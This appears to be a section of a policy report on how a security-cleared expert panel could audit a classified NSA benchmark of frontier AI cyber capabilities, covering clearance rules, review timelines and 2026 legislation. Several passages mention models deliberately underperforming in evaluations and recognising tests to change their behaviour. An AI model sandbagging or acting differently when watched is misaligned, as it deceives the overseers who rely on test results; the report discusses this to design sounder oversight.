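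JASON did much worse on general AI. It advised the Pentagon to spend only modestly on AGI, which it called "not currently a rapidly advancing area of AI" and described as small in both researchers and funding. It also called claims of existential threats from AI "at best uninformed". It attributed this view partly to most computer scientists but also endorsed it, arguing that the fears came from dire predictions about one small area of research.

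This may have accurately described the people who called their work AGI in 2016, but it was a poor guide to what came next, because general abilities emerged from the neural networks that JASON admired and not from a separate small field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes general-purpose models doing work that used to need specialised biology models. Other general-purpose models write software and prove theorems. JASON had noticed that successes in AI kept shifting the boundary between AI and AGI, but didn't consider how far a run of them might shift it.

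The word "uninformed" also no longer fits, because some of the people warning of the danger clearly know the subject, even though they could be mistaken about the danger itself. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies the successes JASON praised, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control.

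Few experts in 2016 foresaw how quickly AI would improve. Max Tegmark, who co-founded an organisation that works on existential risks, told Motherboard he agreed that such threats were unlikely in the near term. JASON also recommended that the Pentagon keep knowledgeable staff to track the fastest-moving parts of AI, and they could have warned it when the report went out of date. The members might have foreseen more of AI's progress if they had heard from more of the company laboratories building the largest systems. A panel on frontier AI would have to hear from those companies, despite their stake in its conclusions.

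### What a fair score would require

A rough tally of the three cases is one finding that was probably wrong, one that was probably right about a narrow question, and one report that was right about the technology of its day but wrong about where it was going. This tally isn't a reliable error rate. The Vela flash and the diplomats' illnesses are famous because experts couldn't agree about them, so they are harder than the average study. The Ruina panel also wasn't JASON, although it included JASON members.

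Three cases would be too few to estimate how often panels are right, even if someone had chosen them at random. A panel that was right only 37 per cent of the time would still get all three right about once in 20 tries. If an auditor checked 50 randomly chosen findings and 40 proved correct, the auditor could estimate the success rate at 80 per cent, give or take about 11 points.

To score panels fairly, an auditor would draw a random sample from a list of all the declassified reports. One group of readers, who don't know what happened, would pick out the claims that later events could confirm or refute. A second group would look up the outcomes. They would separately count the claims that nobody can yet settle, such as those about the cause of the diplomats' illnesses, because dropping them would make the record look clearer than it is.

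The scorers would also need to know how confident each panel was. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. A low score is good. Applied to the Vela flash, it gives these results:

| Who | Stated chance of an explosion | Score if there was one | Score if there wasn't |
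|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| A panel member quoted in 1980 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Muller in 2019 | About 0% | About 1 | About 0 |

The panel gave no number, and its members evidently meant different things by "probably not". The member quoted in 1980 thought the odds were four to one against an explosion, while Muller was nearly certain there had not been one. An AI panel could avoid this ambiguity by attaching a probability to each main finding and recording the members' individual estimates.

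To judge whether a panel was worth having, the auditor would check its accuracy and also compare its findings with what the agency's own scientists thought at the time, given the same evidence. A panel that is right 80 per cent of the time adds little if the agency is already right as often, unless the panel catches the agency's most serious mistakes. In the Vela case, the government's scientists may well have been right and the outsiders wrong.

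Declassified reports may not be typical of the secret ones. They are older, and officials may have been slower to release those that proved embarrassing. Cleared auditors could apply the same method to a sample of reports that are still classified and publish only the totals.

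## Whom security clearances keep off an AI panel

A cleared panel on frontier AI would need members who understand the largest AI systems well. But an agency can show a classified benchmark only to people it has cleared, and many AI specialists can't get a clearance, would have to wait most of a year for one, or don't want one.

### Citizens only

American clearances are for American citizens. President Clinton set out the general rule in *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995), and it still applies. A researcher who has lived in California for 15 years on a green card doesn't qualify, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. (DCSA, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, carries out most of the government's background investigations.)

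A non-citizen can occasionally get a "limited access authorization" instead of a clearance. Federal rules for contractors (eCFR) allow this only if a contract urgently needs the person's unusual expertise and no citizen who has or could get a clearance is readily available. Investigators must also be able to look into the person's past ten years. The authorization covers one project and ends with it.

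It also goes no higher than Secret, and it doesn't cover intelligence information or anything the United States hasn't approved for release to the person's own country, so a British specialist might see more than an Indian one. If the NSA has classified its benchmark as Top Secret, a panel run through a contractor, as JASON is, couldn't show it to any foreign member. If the benchmark is only Secret, the panel might be able to show it, unless the tasks drew on intelligence. The officials who choose the classification level therefore also decide, perhaps without thinking about it, whether a foreign expert can check the test.

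An agency may be able to avoid these restrictions by engaging consultants directly. The contractor rules don't apply to such consultants, and Clinton's order lets the head of an agency make exceptions to the limits on non-citizens for substantial national security reasons. The NSA's director could perhaps admit a Canadian specialist whom JASON's host organisation couldn't. But the director, whose test was under review, would then be choosing one of the reviewers.

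### Family, money and drugs

A citizen still has to pass the background investigation. Officials judge the results by 13 guidelines, which the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints in full. Officials are supposed to weigh the whole person rather than automatically reject someone over a single problem, but they must resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security".

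The guideline on foreign influence could cause the most trouble for AI researchers. It covers contact with relatives, friends and professional associates who live abroad or are foreign citizens, if the contact creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or exploitation. It also covers people the applicant lives with and substantial investments in a foreign business. Officials consider which country is involved and whether it is known to target Americans to get secrets.

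Reasonable officials could disagree about whether to clear a naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai and who writes papers with two former classmates there. Casual and infrequent contact would have helped her case, but hers is neither. She could point to her husband, children and 20-year career in the United States, since officials may accept that someone's ties to America are strong enough that they would resolve any conflict of interest in its favour.

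Past drug use is less of an obstacle than many people probably expect. In a review of 627 appeals, ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with clearances, found that drug cases usually involved applicants who had hidden their use or said they meant to continue, often because their state allowed marijuana. Someone who stopped years ago and admits the drug use has a much better chance. But past use can still lead to a denial and a long wait. In March 2026, an administrative judge denied an applicant a clearance over drug involvement, more than two and a half years after the application (*ISCR Case No. 25-00900*, Hogan, 2026).

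Few applicants are refused outright. *Security Clearance Denial Rates* (Jones) contains the last official figures for individual intelligence agencies, which cover fiscal 2015. The CIA turned down 8.5 per cent of initial applicants, the NSA 6.1 per cent and the State Department 0.1 per cent. The agencies count denials differently, because some drop unsuitable applicants earlier without recording a denial.

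Jones also gives the reasons for 486 denials to contractors' employees in 2017. Some cases involved more than one.

| Reason cited | Cases out of 486 |
|---|---|
| Money problems | 378 |
| Personal conduct | 102 |
| Drug use | 66 |
| Foreign influence | 33 |

Debt is probably less common among AI specialists than among defence workers generally, and foreign ties are probably more common, so a table for AI applicants might look quite different. These figures also leave out people who never applied because they expected to fail. In *ISCR Case No. 25-01240* (Harvey, 2026), another judge refused an applicant partly over foreign influence, but finances and personal conduct also counted against the applicant, so even this individual case doesn't show whether foreign ties alone would have led to refusal.

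### Eight months for an answer

A contractor's employee who applies for a Top Secret clearance now waits 243 days on average, ClearanceJobs reports. The paperwork takes 20 days, the investigation 97, and the official decision on the findings 126. At that pace, a specialist whom JASON recruited in January could start reading the benchmark's tasks in September, after the summer session had ended.

The government publishes several other figures, which are easy to confuse.

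| What the figure covers | Days |
|---|---|
| Contractors' Top Secret cases, all cases, latest figure | 243 |
| Contractors' Top Secret cases, fastest 90 per cent, October to December 2025 | 227 |
| High-risk positions across the government, fastest 90 per cent, January to March 2026 | 148 |
| Official target for high-risk positions | 75 |
| Preliminary decision for high-risk positions, April to June 2026 | about 24 |

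The second figure comes from ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance q1 2026 update* (2026), and the last three from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees vetting across the government, used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases and is now starting to count them all, so the rise from 227 to 243 days doesn't prove that the process has slowed. The contractor figures are the most relevant to a panel like JASON, whose members work through a contractor.

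Official figures on security clearances may be wrong. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), GAO checked 305 statistics from seven agencies and found 63 per cent of them inaccurate or incomplete. Between 2020 and 2024, much of what the government told Congress and the public about clearance times understated them.

The queue has also started to grow again. It fell to 98,000 investigations in January 2026, then rose to more than 152,000 by the quarter that ended in June, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council's main report gives 121,000 for the same quarter, perhaps because the two documents count different kinds of case. Government agencies are waiting too. CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearances in September, according to DiMolfetta's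 *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026).

An eight-month wait matters less to a panel that adds only a few members a year, as JASON does, than to a committee set up for a single study. But it gives anyone in a hurry a reason to choose people who already have clearances, since moving a cleared person to a new organisation within the Pentagon takes about two days. A panel assembled that way would consist largely of former officials, defence contractors and scientists from the weapons laboratories. They might be very good, but they would bring less of the outside perspective that a panel is supposed to provide.

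### Secrets for life

A new member must sign a lifelong non-disclosure agreement before she sees anything secret. Clinton's order also requires her to let investigators examine her bank records, credit reports and foreign travel under certain conditions, such as unexplained wealth. Her consent lasts for as long as she has access and for three years afterwards.

People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign a further agreement that binds them for life. They must submit any writing that touches on that intelligence for official review before showing it to anyone without clearance. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book, even though the government hadn't claimed that it contained classified information.

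A panel member doesn't have to submit everything she writes for review before publication. A paper on image recognition would be exempt. But if she has read the NSA's secret benchmark and later has her own idea about how AI models find flaws in software, she may have to submit her paper, wait while a rival publishes, and answer questions about where the idea came from. A nuclear weapons expert usually knows which parts of his work are secret, but an AI specialist's public research may be on almost exactly the same subject as the secret benchmark, and her career depends on publishing it quickly.

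It is hard to say how many AI researchers would refuse on these grounds. The Performance Accountability Council admits that many qualified people have given up on government work because of the vetting process. Some would object to the work itself. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. Checking whether a secret test is sound is very different from analysing drone footage, and some of those who signed might be glad to do it. But given what happened to the Jasons who worked on Vietnam, a cautious professor could reasonably worry that she wouldn't be allowed to explain the difference.

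### Where the specialists come from

MacroPolo, an American think tank that studied China, looked at researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Of the leading researchers at American institutions, 37 per cent had taken their first degree in the United States and 38 per cent in China.

Someone born or educated abroad may be an American citizen. Wolfgang Panofsky, Hans Bethe and Freeman Dyson, who all advised the government on secret matters, were born in Europe and became Americans. About half of all immigrants in the United States are now citizens. The share among AI researchers may well be lower, because many came recently as students and people from India and China can wait years for a green card. MacroPolo's figures therefore don't show how many AI researchers are ineligible, but they suggest that many eligible researchers have family in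 China, and the guideline on foreign influence is likely to be hardest to satisfy for people with family there.

Other leading specialists don't live in the United States. The neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio live in Canada and aren't American citizens. Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research all have their main offices in London. An American panel could invite these specialists to give evidence, but it couldn't ask most of them whether the secret tasks were any good.

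Many of the remaining specialists work for companies. Stanford University's AI Index found that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities went into industry in 2022, compared with about 40 per cent in 2011. Professors have ties to companies too. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, traced the funding of AI faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half had received money from large technology companies at some point.

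Ties to an AI company don't prevent anyone from getting a security clearance. An American engineer at OpenAI can hold one, so a panel that judged a test of OpenAI's models would still have to decide whether to admit her.

### From 100 specialists to 13

An example with made-up numbers shows how these losses combine. If 40 of 100 AI specialists working in the United States are citizens, and half of those 40 accept vetting, 20 remain. If two-thirds of those 20 have no disqualifying tie to an AI company, the panel can choose from about 13 people.

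Published figures can replace some of the guesses. The low estimate below treats everyone with a foreign first degree as a non-citizen and every job in industry as a disqualifying tie. The high estimate suits a panel that excludes only people with a current stake in the companies whose models are tested. It assumes that half of those with foreign degrees have become citizens, and keeps the guess that two-thirds have no disqualifying tie. Nobody seems to know how many specialists would agree to vetting, so both estimates keep the guess of one half and subtract the NSA's 6.1 per cent denial rate.

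| | Made-up example | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 40% | 37% | 68% |
| Accept vetting and pass | 50% | 47% | 47% |
| No disqualifying company tie | 67% | 30% | 67% |
| **Remaining from 100** | **13** | **5** | **21** |
| Remaining without the citizenship rule | 33 | 14 | 31 |
| Remaining if everyone accepted vetting and passed | 27 | 11 | 46 |
| Remaining if company ties didn't matter | 20 | 17 | 32 |

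In the made-up example, the citizenship rule removes 60 people and company ties remove seven, but most of that gap arises because the citizenship rule is applied first. The last three rows compare the filters more fairly because each drops one filter and keeps the other two. Citizenship matters most in the made-up example, company ties in the low estimate, and willingness to accept vetting in the high one.

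The company filter is the easiest to loosen. A panel could admit someone who once had a Google fellowship, disclose it and keep her out of decisions about Google's models. It can't make a similar exception for citizenship, which is probably the most serious filter that a clearance imposes on an AI panel. The estimate of willingness is the most uncertain number in the table and one of the easiest to improve. Somebody could ask a few hundred conference authors whether they are citizens and whether they would apply.

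Multiplying the percentages is also accurate only if the filters are independent, which is unlikely. For example, citizens with foreign degrees may be more likely than other citizens to fail the investigation. If so, the high estimate is too high.

The absolute numbers are less discouraging. If 2,000 people in the United States knew enough to review an AI cyber test, between 100 and 420 of them would remain, which is more than JASON's roughly 70 members. Narrow specialities would be harder to cover. If just 20 people understood how to tell that a model had recognised a test and changed its behaviour, the same percentages would leave between one and four, who might not be available.

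### Taking a clearance away

An agency can also remove a panel member after she joins. The best-known case is J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisory committee, which in 1949 opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

The Atomic Energy Commission suspended J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953. The charges concerned his past associations with communists, most of which officials had known about for years, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board held hearings in the spring of 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance, and on 29 June the Commission agreed by four votes to one. His contract as a consultant was due to expire the next day, so the Commission could have ended his role by letting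 it lapse. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the decision because the process had been flawed.

The revocations of 2025 were much quicker. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former officials, most of whom had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. In April he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. He also suspended the clearances of people at Krebs's employer, the security company SentinelOne, and Krebs resigned within days. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, reportedly including Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief data scientist, who worked on AI.

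The administration accused many of these people of misusing intelligence for political ends, and a government needs a way to remove someone who abuses access to secrets. Some had retired and lost little in practice. But Krebs's case is a worrying precedent for a panel of professors, because a member might accept the risk to her own clearance and still hesitate if her university colleagues could lose theirs.

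Clinton's order gives some rights to anyone who loses a clearance. They should get a written explanation and a chance to reply, and can appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. But the head of the agency can withhold any of these steps by certifying that the step would damage national security, and can also make the final decision personally. The courts offer limited help because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance and that granting one is a judgement for the executive branch.

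An agency can also leave a member's clearance alone and decide that she no longer needs access to the benchmark. The order makes that decision "conclusive", so she can't appeal. JASON's rule against letting sponsors choose members wouldn't prevent this. DARPA failed to put three people on the panel in 2002, but a sponsor could effectively remove members by no longer showing them its secrets. The public might never find out, because JASON doesn't publish its members' names. National Academies committees publish theirs, and their members could at least say that they had lost access.

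### The British rule

The UK puts more weight on where applicants have lived. Under its vetting rules, people who need regular access to Secret material should normally have lived in the country for five years, or ten years for Top Secret. Foreign nationals can qualify for both levels, although the intelligence agencies and some other employers reserve posts for British citizens.

The reason is that investigators need records to check, and they can check a French researcher who has spent ten years in Manchester more easily than a British one who has spent ten years in Singapore. The American rules for limited access similarly require that investigators be able to examine a person's past ten years, but they add this to all the other restrictions.

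A British-style rule would help a researcher with a green card who has lived in California for 15 years. It would help recent arrivals less, and it would not help Hinton, who is in Toronto. British officials also look at foreign ties, so relatives in China might still count against an applicant. The rule would also exclude some people whom the American rule admits, such as an American just back from a decade at a laboratory in Zurich. It is probably still the better rule for AI, because so many specialists have moved to the country where they work. An American panel could not adopt it unless Clinton's order were changed.

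### What can be said for the requirement

The benchmark probably contains working methods for breaking into networks, and perhaps signs of what American intelligence knows about other countries' hackers. A foreign intelligence service would want both, and a leak could also make the whole benchmark worthless. A panel member with relatives under a foreign government's control might face terrible pressure to share the material. Vetting is meant to find such people before they see anything. It isn't reliable, since Edward Snowden had a clearance, but it can still be useful.

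Some people also wait less time than the averages suggest. Federal rules in the eCFR let officials give a citizen temporary access to Top Secret information while the investigation continues, normally for up to a year. According to the Performance Accountability Council, about 80 per cent of people being vetted across the government can start work before the final decision, though this doesn't necessarily give them access to classified information. Someone who already has a Secret clearance can sometimes see specified material at a higher level for up to 180 days, and an agency can clear someone for a single project.

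These exceptions would help an American professor with a simple background but do little for the specialists whom the rules exclude most often. Officials can grant temporary access only to citizens about whom they have found nothing adverse. Clearance for a single project still requires the usual investigation. The agency that owns intelligence information decides whether temporary access is enough to see it. The agency can also withdraw temporary access with no right of appeal, so a panel that relied on it would be easier to intimidate.

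Much of the work needs no clearance. A researcher in Montreal can study how models behave when they recognise a test, or how many attempts a fair test should allow, and publish the results for the cleared members to use. The Academies' cryptography committee did its work with three members who weren't fully cleared. Foreign specialists could also write new test tasks for the panel without seeing the existing ones. If a model that scored badly on the secret benchmark did well on theirs, the cleared members would have good reason to look for a fault.

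## What a cleared AI panel would need: a 30-day review worked through

Suppose a company gives the government a new model on 1 March and plans to give it to trusted partners on 31 March. The NSA tests the model on a classified benchmark of 200 tasks, and it solves 62. The threshold for a covered model is 80, so the agency's staff expect to leave this one uncovered. Before deciding, they ask a cleared panel whether they can trust the result.

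These numbers are made up. The order's 30 days formally apply to models that officials have already designated, so a real model with a low score might get no review period.

### What the panel would have to see

The panel should read many of the tasks before March. It would look for tasks whose solutions are already online and tasks that no longer resemble a real attack. Members needn't read all 200, because if 20 of them had published solutions, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of those about 97 per cent of the time.

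The panel also needs the records of the test runs, especially the failures. Suppose members read 40 of the 138 failed attempts, chosen at random, and find that in eight of them the model refused the task or the testing software broke. That suggests about 28 such failures in all, though with a sample of only 40 the true number could be anywhere from about 10 to 45. If the model could have solved all 28, its score would be 90 and it would be covered, but if it could have solved only half, its score would be 76 and it wouldn't be. The panel couldn't say which side of the threshold the model belongs on, but it could tell the NSA to fix the faults and repeat the failed runs.

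The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a one in ten chance of solving a task, a tester who tries once will usually record a failure, but an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The panel then has to know which version of the model the NSA tested. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, the leading companies asked to keep comparing variants of a model during development without government interference, and the White House reportedly agreed. Comparing variants is normal in software development, but it means a company could launch a different version from the one it submitted. The company could give the panel a digital fingerprint of the tested files, a short code that changes if the files do, and someone could check it against the launched version.

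A member with a Top Secret clearance might still be denied access to the model. The order, as published in the Federal Register, says a company's access agreement can include conditions on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. A company could reasonably object to a professor who advises its rival.

The model may also have done badly on purpose. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) notes that models have strategically underperformed in evaluations, and that failing to find such behaviour doesn't prove it is absent. Apollo recommends that agencies write down the results they expect before they run this kind of test. The NSA could do the same with its benchmark. If its staff had predicted a score of 110 and the model got 62, the gap would be a reason to investigate further.

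Finally, the panel needs to know what kind of attacker the threshold of 80 represents. A criminal with $1,000 of computing power and a foreign intelligence service with hundreds of staff would get very different results from the same model. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on a proposal by OpenAI, warned that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use classified intelligence in model testing don't yet exist in usable form. She thought setting them up could be harder than gathering the intelligence.

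To get around the problem, two members could read the intelligence and write a description of the attacker for the others. Officials may already have the authority to show a panel the test results, because the order requires them to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate".

### Who would do what, and when

Six to eight people could probably do the secret part of this review, but they would all need to hold the right clearances before March. Other specialists could do a good deal of work without a clearance.

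| When | Cleared members | Specialists without clearances |
|---|---|---|
| Before March | Audit the tasks, scoring rules and threshold | Write public tasks of the same general kind and study how many attempts a fair test needs |
| Days 1–10 | Watch some of the NSA's test runs | Run the public tasks on the company's earlier models |
| Days 11–20 | Read the failed attempts and ask for repeats | Look inside the company for signs that the model recognises tests |
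| Days 21–26 | Write the finding, including any dissent | Criticise the unclassified description of the methods |
| Days 27–30 | Settle the public statement with security officers | |
| After launch | Check that the company launched the version it submitted | Run the public tasks on the new model |

The work inside the company would suit embedded evaluators, who could read training records without seeing any of the NSA's tasks. The timetable is so tight that if the NSA took 20 days over its test instead of ten, the cleared members would have almost no time to read the failures, let alone wait for repeats.

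Four days is also far less than officials have needed to clear some reports, such as the one on the power grid. The panel could shorten the security review by agreeing on a form in advance. Security officers would approve the form's wording once and then check only what the panel had filled in.

The form might record whether members saw the tasks, the test records, the model and the description of the attacker. It would give the panel's conclusion as "reliable", "reliable with limits" or "unreliable", with a probability and the number of members who disagreed. It would leave out the score, the threshold and the tasks. The companies and trusted partners who rely on the test have a good reason to know if it is unreliable. An official could object that attackers would also learn that the benchmark has a flaw, but they wouldn't learn from the form where the flaw is.

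### How quickly a finding goes out of date

METR tracks AI progress by "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by about 21% during a 30-day review.

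A forum post, *METR time horizons*, puts the pace before 2024 at about threefold a year, so the last column below shows what would happen if progress slowed to that rate.

| Period | Length | Growth at METR's latest rate | Growth at the pre-2024 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal access to a model | 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| A JASON study | 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Wait for a contractor's Top Secret clearance | 243 days | 4.7 times | 2.1 times |
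| The Academies' cryptography committee | 18 months | 32 times | 5.2 times |

METR found that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, the limit would rise to about 86 hours by the end of a six-month study and to 864 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work, by the end of an 18-month study.

The trend may not last that long. The forum post had already calculated a rate of tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet. METR's tasks also largely involve software, and a model that can work three times as long isn't necessarily three times as good at breaking into networks.

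Some of a panel's findings would stay true longer than others. If members find that the scoring counts refusals as failures, that will hold until someone changes the scoring, however capable the models become. But a finding that the tasks are hard enough to separate dangerous models from safe ones could stop being true within months.

METR has had this trouble with its own tests. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so it had to build longer ones. Another forum post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, estimates that just timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than $1 million, about twice the price of a JASON study. At METR's rate, models with a 27-hour horizon would reach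 32 hours in less than a month.

The NSA's tasks may be different, but it will probably have to replace the hardest ones several times a year to keep the benchmark current. If a panel inspected the tasks only once, its assessment would soon no longer apply to the version in use.

### Checking the method or ruling on each model

If the government tested 20 models a year and each took four members two weeks, a panel that ruled on every model would have 160 weeks of work. It would need 27 people if members gave six weeks a year, as Jasons do. Auditing the methods three times a year, with six members working three weeks each time, would take 54 weeks of work, or nine people. Either way, members would have to spread their six weeks across the year, which would be much harder for professors than a summer session in La Jolla.

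The panel would also be under pressure to finish on time. Khan pointed out that OpenAI's proposal would make a government evaluation compulsory but let a company release its model if the evaluators missed the deadline. The requirement would then depend on the evaluators having the capacity to finish in time. Officials might similarly go ahead without a panel that had to approve every model.

The panel would also share the blame for decisions it couldn't explain. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA scrutinised unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". If a panel had ruled on each of those models, a company might blame it for a rejection that officials made for other reasons.

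But a panel that looked only at methods would have missed the eight faulty runs in March. Software can break during a run even if the benchmark and its scoring rules are excellent. An auditor reading the test plan also wouldn't notice a badly set up environment, like the one in the Meta test.

A standing panel could work mostly on methods and also examine a few models. It might choose four a year at random, without telling the NSA beforehand which ones. If each review took eight weeks of work, the panel would need about 15 people in total. It could also examine any model that scored close to the threshold or far from the NSA's written prediction. The model in the March example would qualify if the agency had predicted 110.

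### What the 2026 proposals would provide

Three serious bills on frontier AI are before Congress (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 4 December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes a paper on the executive order, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

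| Proposal | Who would assess models | Who would have the final say |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary, who could block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, which would have to approve each advanced model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, though without binding federal safety standards |
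| Federation of American Scientists | Federally funded research centres | Federal agencies with clearances |

The bills' sponsors mainly want someone to check the companies. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says it "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, had called in September for independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). That same month, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen others asked the Senate for compulsory, independent audits (ARI 2026).

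The White House has also moved toward external review. Its "SI Force", a task force on what it calls super intelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

All this could make companies safer without showing whether the NSA's benchmark works. Even if an auditor confirmed that a company submitted the right model, the agency could still grade it incorrectly. The SAFE AI Act would have the government run more of the tests, and someone else ought to check those too. Hashim and colleagues mention no cleared panel in their comparison of the bills.

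In its paper, the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It wants the Defense Department to designate federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. These centres are private organisations that work for a government sponsor under a long-term agreement. The paper's candidates include centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, both of which have hosted JASON. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies.

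This is the closest of the four proposals to a cleared panel, and probably the quickest to start. But the assessors would depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The paper presents the centres' existing work for the agencies as an advantage. It does help get the job done, but it also gives a centre a reason not to offend a regular customer. The assessors would be the centres' own employees, whereas a Jason has a university job to go back to.

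The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a similar centre for the Commerce Department. Such a centre would at least give the assessors a sponsor outside the Pentagon.

### Choices for anyone drafting a panel into law

To add a panel to one of these bills, Congress would first have to decide who picks the members. Even if members chose one another, as at JASON, somebody would have to choose the first group. The National Academies could do that and publish the names. The panel could then elect its own members, for terms of perhaps three years. JASON's slow turnover would be a serious handicap for such a panel, since even three years is ten doublings at METR's rate.

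The panel would also need a second sponsor, with a contract separate from the Pentagon's, to avoid a repeat of JASON's trouble in 2019. The Commerce Department would be an obvious choice, since all three bills would put a regulator there. The Energy Department is another possibility, since it would run evaluations of advanced AI, some of them classified, under a 2025 bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

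A law could take a long time to have any effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave a new under secretary 180 days for each of its main sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Officials could set up a panel sooner under an existing contract and later ask Congress to make it permanent, though they could shut it down before Congress acted.

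The law would need to guarantee a public summary and specify who settles disputes over redactions. Khan suggested something similar for the safety reports that companies publish, with a regulator holding the full version in confidence and an adjudicator ruling on disputed redactions. For a panel, the adjudicator would need a clearance and should not work for the NSA.

Dissent is easy to record, but an average can hide it. Suppose six members put the chance that the March result is right at 90, 85, 80, 80, 75 and 20 per cent. Five members are fairly sure and one thinks the result is probably wrong, but the average of about 72 per cent suggests that all six are mildly confident. Publishing the six numbers without names would show the disagreement, and the full report could give the dissenter's reasons.

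Congress should get that full report directly from the panel. On 3 August, five Democratic senators already asked the administration whether independent experts would take part in the testing and what appeal a company would have. Campus Technology reports that they wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The stated purpose of the bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to give legislators empirical evidence for their oversight of AI, and a panel's reports would be part of that evidence.

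### When the companies find the secret first

In December 2026, a dispute over encryption raised a different problem for outside review. The companies had made the discovery themselves, so reviewers had no government benchmark to check.

At least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testers that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reported that they had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

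On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings but announced no pause. Three days later the NSA was disputing the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

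The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favoured careful disclosure, but thought nobody could count on such discoveries staying within one country or a handful of laboratories. The joint statement gives her argument some support, because if two companies found weaknesses independently, a third presumably could too.

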